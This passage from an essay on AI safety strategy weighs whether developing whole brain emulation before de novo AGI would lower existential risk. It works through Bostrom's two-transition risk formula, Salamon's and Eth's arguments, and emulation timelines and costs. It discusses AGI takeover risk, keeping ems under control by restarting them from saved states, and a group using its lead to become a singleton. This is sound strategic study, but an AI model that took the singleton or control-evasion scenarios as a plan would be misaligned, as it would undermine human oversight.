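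METR found a similar contrast in its broader tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues assessed public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

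These failures are weak evidence about how emulated researchers would perform. A faithful em of a first-rate scientist would have that scientist's judgment about which problems to pursue and which results to believe, the abilities today's models most lack. It could also run a project from start to finish at full speed. At Anthropic, by contrast, people still seem to lead most of the research, judging by the company's own figures, reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell 2026). But ems would get tired, forget things and, at least at first, cost far more to run than today's models.

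The need for experiments applies to both, because the research requires them no matter who does it. The size of the speed-up is harder to apply to ems, because Anthropic's researchers are improving a method that already works, and METR measured their progress mostly on tasks with clear answers. If ems came first, em researchers might still be looking for a method that works, and extra labour could help much more or much less with that search.

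## What the argument means for developing emulation first

The WBE-first strategy is to develop whole brain emulation before de novo AGI to lower the risk from AGI. If emulated researchers would soon build a de novo AGI, the strategy can only postpone that risk, perhaps not for long, and leave ems rather than biological humans to deal with it. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much better ems would handle AGI and how dangerous it would be to create ems.

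### Two risky transitions

Bostrom analysed the strategy of developing emulation first in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He was concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If de novo AGI comes first, humanity faces one dangerous transition. Emulation might still follow, but de novo AGI would by then be the more powerful technology, so he expected the main danger to have passed. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive the arrival of ems and then that of de novo AGI.

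In symbols, emulation first is safer only if

*r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁) × *r*₂ < *r*

Here *r*₁ is the risk from the arrival of ems, *r*₂ is the risk from de novo AGI in a world that has survived the arrival of ems, and *r* is the risk from de novo AGI in a world without ems.

Suppose *r* is 20% and ems would halve it to 10%. The transition to ems must then carry a risk of less than about 11%. Other assumptions give very different limits:

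| Risk from AGI without ems | Risk from AGI with ems | Highest acceptable risk from creating ems |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 60% | 30% | 43% |

Someone who thinks AGI would probably go well has little reason to accept the extra transition, while someone who expects disaster could accept a lot of risk from ems. Bostrom therefore thought the strategy made most sense for people who are pessimistic about humanity's ability to control AGI.

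Bostrom was also unsure how safe the first transition would be. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists three advantages that ems might have over AI, with his doubts about each. First, we understand human minds better than artificial ones, but we know much less about how modified ems would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Second, ems would inherit human values, but an em might be accurate enough to do a job but not to keep the original person's values, and people with ordinary human values often behave badly. Third, ems might take over the economy more slowly than AI would. That would leave more time to respond, but it would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom considered a drawback. According to the guide, emulation could also arrive abruptly, so it isn't clear that the transition would be slow.

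### Why ems might handle AGI better

The case for the strategy therefore depends heavily on *r*₂ being much lower than *r*. One reason it might be is that ems would be closer to the new AI in speed and numbers than biological humans are, which should make the AI easier to control. It would also help if the ems were cleverer than today's researchers. But a de novo AGI could still be far more capable than any em, so these advantages might not be enough for ems to control it.

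Another reason is that people know roughly what motivates other people. Salamon argued that society could prepare safety measures for ems before the technology existed, because ems would be fairly well understood. Their employers could test one em repeatedly from the same saved state, then put it in a carefully limited role where its behaviour was predictable. She accepted that moral objections might rule this out. Even without such controls, she thought ems might think further ahead than we do, since they could live indefinitely and would already have lived through one radical technological change.

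The most striking advantage is extra time. Salamon pointed out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the leading group in emulation had a similar lead and ran its ems at 1,000 times human speed, the ems would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up. In Bostrom's example, the leader is only six months ahead but runs its ems at 100,000 times human speed, which gives them 50,000 subjective years. The ems could also make many copies of themselves to work on separate parts of the problem. If the group used its lead to become a singleton, it would have no deadline.

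These figures depend on the assumed speeds. djbinder's memo puts the limit for an em on current chips at about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give 20 subjective years and Bostrom's six months would give two and a half. Twenty extra years of safety research would be valuable, but the leading group might well need all of them.

### The same speed brings AGI closer

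Fast ems could also spend their time building AGI. Suppose an unsafe de novo AGI takes 40 years of thinking at human speed to build, and a safe one takes 400. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed could build the unsafe one in about two weeks, but the safe one would still take ten times as long, about five months.

Speed helps because it lets the leading group finish both jobs before its rivals have any ems. In this example, a four-year lead is ample. But the group would have to refrain, for more than four months of calendar time, from building something it already knew how to build. The ems would experience this as 360 years, and few human institutions have kept to any policy for that long. Restarting ems from saved states could stop their goals from drifting, as Salamon noted, though their managers would have to stay cautious too.

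The group would also have to be left undisturbed. Anyone who stole an em's file and had enough computers to run it could end the lead at once. A rival that ignored safety would then need only two weeks to build an AGI. Bostrom's example avoids these difficulties by assuming that the first ems are patient, cooperative and focused on safety, and that nobody interrupts them.

Extra speed could favour safety if AGI research had to wait for experiments while safety research was mostly thinking. During each long training run, fast ems would have years of subjective time to study the system they were training. Salamon argued that ems overseeing AI programs would speed up along with computers, so the programs they were testing would not seem to get faster. Speed would favour safety less if researchers could only learn how to make AGI safe by testing their methods on large models, because safety work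 would then have to wait for experiments too.

Hanson's longer em era wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Ems would have centuries of subjective time in his ten months, enough for a great deal of safety research. But the economy would be fiercely competitive, and any of the many groups with ems could decide to build AGI without waiting for the others.

Bostrom concluded that de novo AGI would probably be less dangerous if ems came first, but that it was "very unclear" which order was safer overall once the risk from creating the ems was included. A short em era makes the comparison even harder, because the transition to AGI might begin before anyone had brought the transition to ems under control.

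### Eth's case for emulation first

Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, accepted in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that de novo AGI would probably follow emulation, and that this later shift would be much riskier than the shift to ems. He still favoured developing emulation first because he thought ems would be better at managing the riskier shift.

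He had several reasons to think creating ems would be fairly safe. The brain tolerates small errors, so an imperfect emulation might still behave acceptably, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. The world also already had seven billion human-level minds, and none had taken it over. This last point is weak, because none of those people could make a million loyal copies of themselves.

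As for the shift to de novo AGI, Eth expected society to choose unusually intelligent and ethical people for emulation, at least while the technology was new and the choice was publicly debated. Ems could also help an AI learn human values. Some methods train an AI on people's feedback, so what it learns is limited by how much feedback they can give. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed could give far more in the same calendar time. He argued that if a team of highly competent ems couldn't build a safe AGI, biological humans would be even less likely to.

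That seems right if both teams have the same opportunity to be careful. But ems might work under much more competitive conditions, as Eth acknowledged. In the economy Hanson describes, employers would copy the most profitable workers, who might not be the most ethical, and firms might neglect safety to stay competitive. Eth also noted that Hanson expects typical ems to be more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Such workers would help with the technical problem, but they wouldn't necessarily stop their employers from racing.

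### What unfinished emulations could lead to

A government or donor can fund research towards emulation but can't ensure that emulation comes first, because the research may lead to something else. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the most promising place to spend extra money, but progress in neuroscience, brain imaging or hardware would also help people build brain-like AI.

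Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three routes. It would be messier than de novo AGI, so it would be harder to give it chosen values. It also wouldn't have the compassion and other human values that a faithful emulation would inherit. He thought it might be better to promote de novo AGI even if emulation would be safer, because pursuing emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead.

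Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 20% if de novo AGI comes first, 30% if neuromorphic AI does, and 14.5% if emulation does (5% from creating ems, then 10% from AGI). A research programme that makes emulation five percentage points more likely to come first, at the expense of de novo AGI, is worthwhile only if it makes neuromorphic AI less than 2.75 points more likely to come first. If the research raises both chances about equally, it does more harm than good.

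Eth supported faster emulation research only if it didn't raise the chance that neuromorphic AI would come first. He proposed developing nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that could record activity inside living brains in great detail. He believed emulation needed this detail, while neuromorphic AI needed only general principles of how the brain works, so the probes would help emulation more. But the probes would also help neuroscientists find those principles.

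The Effective Altruism Forum post that called emulation research net harmful is more pessimistic. Besides producing partial results that AI developers could use, emulation researchers might use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain. That could make the resulting system more capable without making it more human, and it would show AI developers how to do the same. A secret project might avoid this, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years.

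This objection is somewhat weaker now that AI is advancing quickly without detailed models of the brain. djbinder estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But making emulation come first would take a far larger programme, which could also have larger side effects.

### Which is likely to come first

The strategy also needs emulation to be achievable in time. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if it and AGI would otherwise arrive close together, since a modest push could then change which came first. Their arrival times no longer look close.

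Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people were working directly on brain emulation. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing each neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody had recorded every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and nobody could reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure alone. The second problem matters because a detailed scan requires a dead brain.

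Schons, the report's project lead, thinks in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a good emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, could take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, and the costs could be ten times higher.

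Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their builders would combine data from many brains. A generic emulation wouldn't have any particular scientist's knowledge or talent. It might be able to learn AI research, but the argument from emulated researchers starts from copies of people who are already very good at it, and such copies would take longer to develop. Schons became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, but he is now less sure that it would help, given how fast AI is moving.

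In March 2026, Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons controlling a simulated body, which could walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reported that Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and others had mapped a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord that connects it to the body. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that the map covers more than 166,000 neurons.

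Enthusiasts soon used the map to make simulated flies play video games. Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map records the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not the connections' exact strengths or delays, or the electrical properties of each cell. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber, for example, had been trained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

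Work on human brains is at a much earlier stage. In November Stanford announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even a model that predicted brain activity well wouldn't be an emulation unless it also reproduced the processes that cause the activity.

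### Emulation after AGI

djbinder's memo expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it asks how soon emulation could follow. Even a very capable AI would have to wait for physical work. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, partly because lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature. They would then need two to four months to test the method on mice, and another two to four to scan a human brain. djbinder thinks the whole process might take about six months if nearly everything went right, but more likely over a year.

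By that time AI would be cheaper than ems, more capable and easier to improve, so anyone who relied on ems would fall behind. djbinder concludes that the strategy could work only with a global moratorium on AI development that lasted long enough for researchers to create ems and use them.

The memo estimates whether preparing for this would be worthwhile. By its estimate, spending $100 million before AGI would make ems available about nine days sooner. Those nine days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the ems were ready, and djbinder puts the chance of that at about 0.3%. The memo also assumes a 10% chance that ems would be useful for safety at all, a 10% chance that a moratorium would then be politically possible, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if the ems arrived in time. Multiplied together, these figures give a reduction in existential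 risk of about three in a million. All the inputs are guesses, but several would have to be much too low for the investment to be worthwhile on these grounds.

Salamon raised a version of this order in 2011, when she suggested that a partly controlled AGI might create emulations, which would then help build a more sophisticated AGI. In that case the ems wouldn't have to discover how to build an AGI, because one would already exist. The length of the em era would depend mainly on how long the moratorium held. The moratorium would have to restrain the ems as well, and they could improve the existing AI much faster than the people who had agreed to stop.
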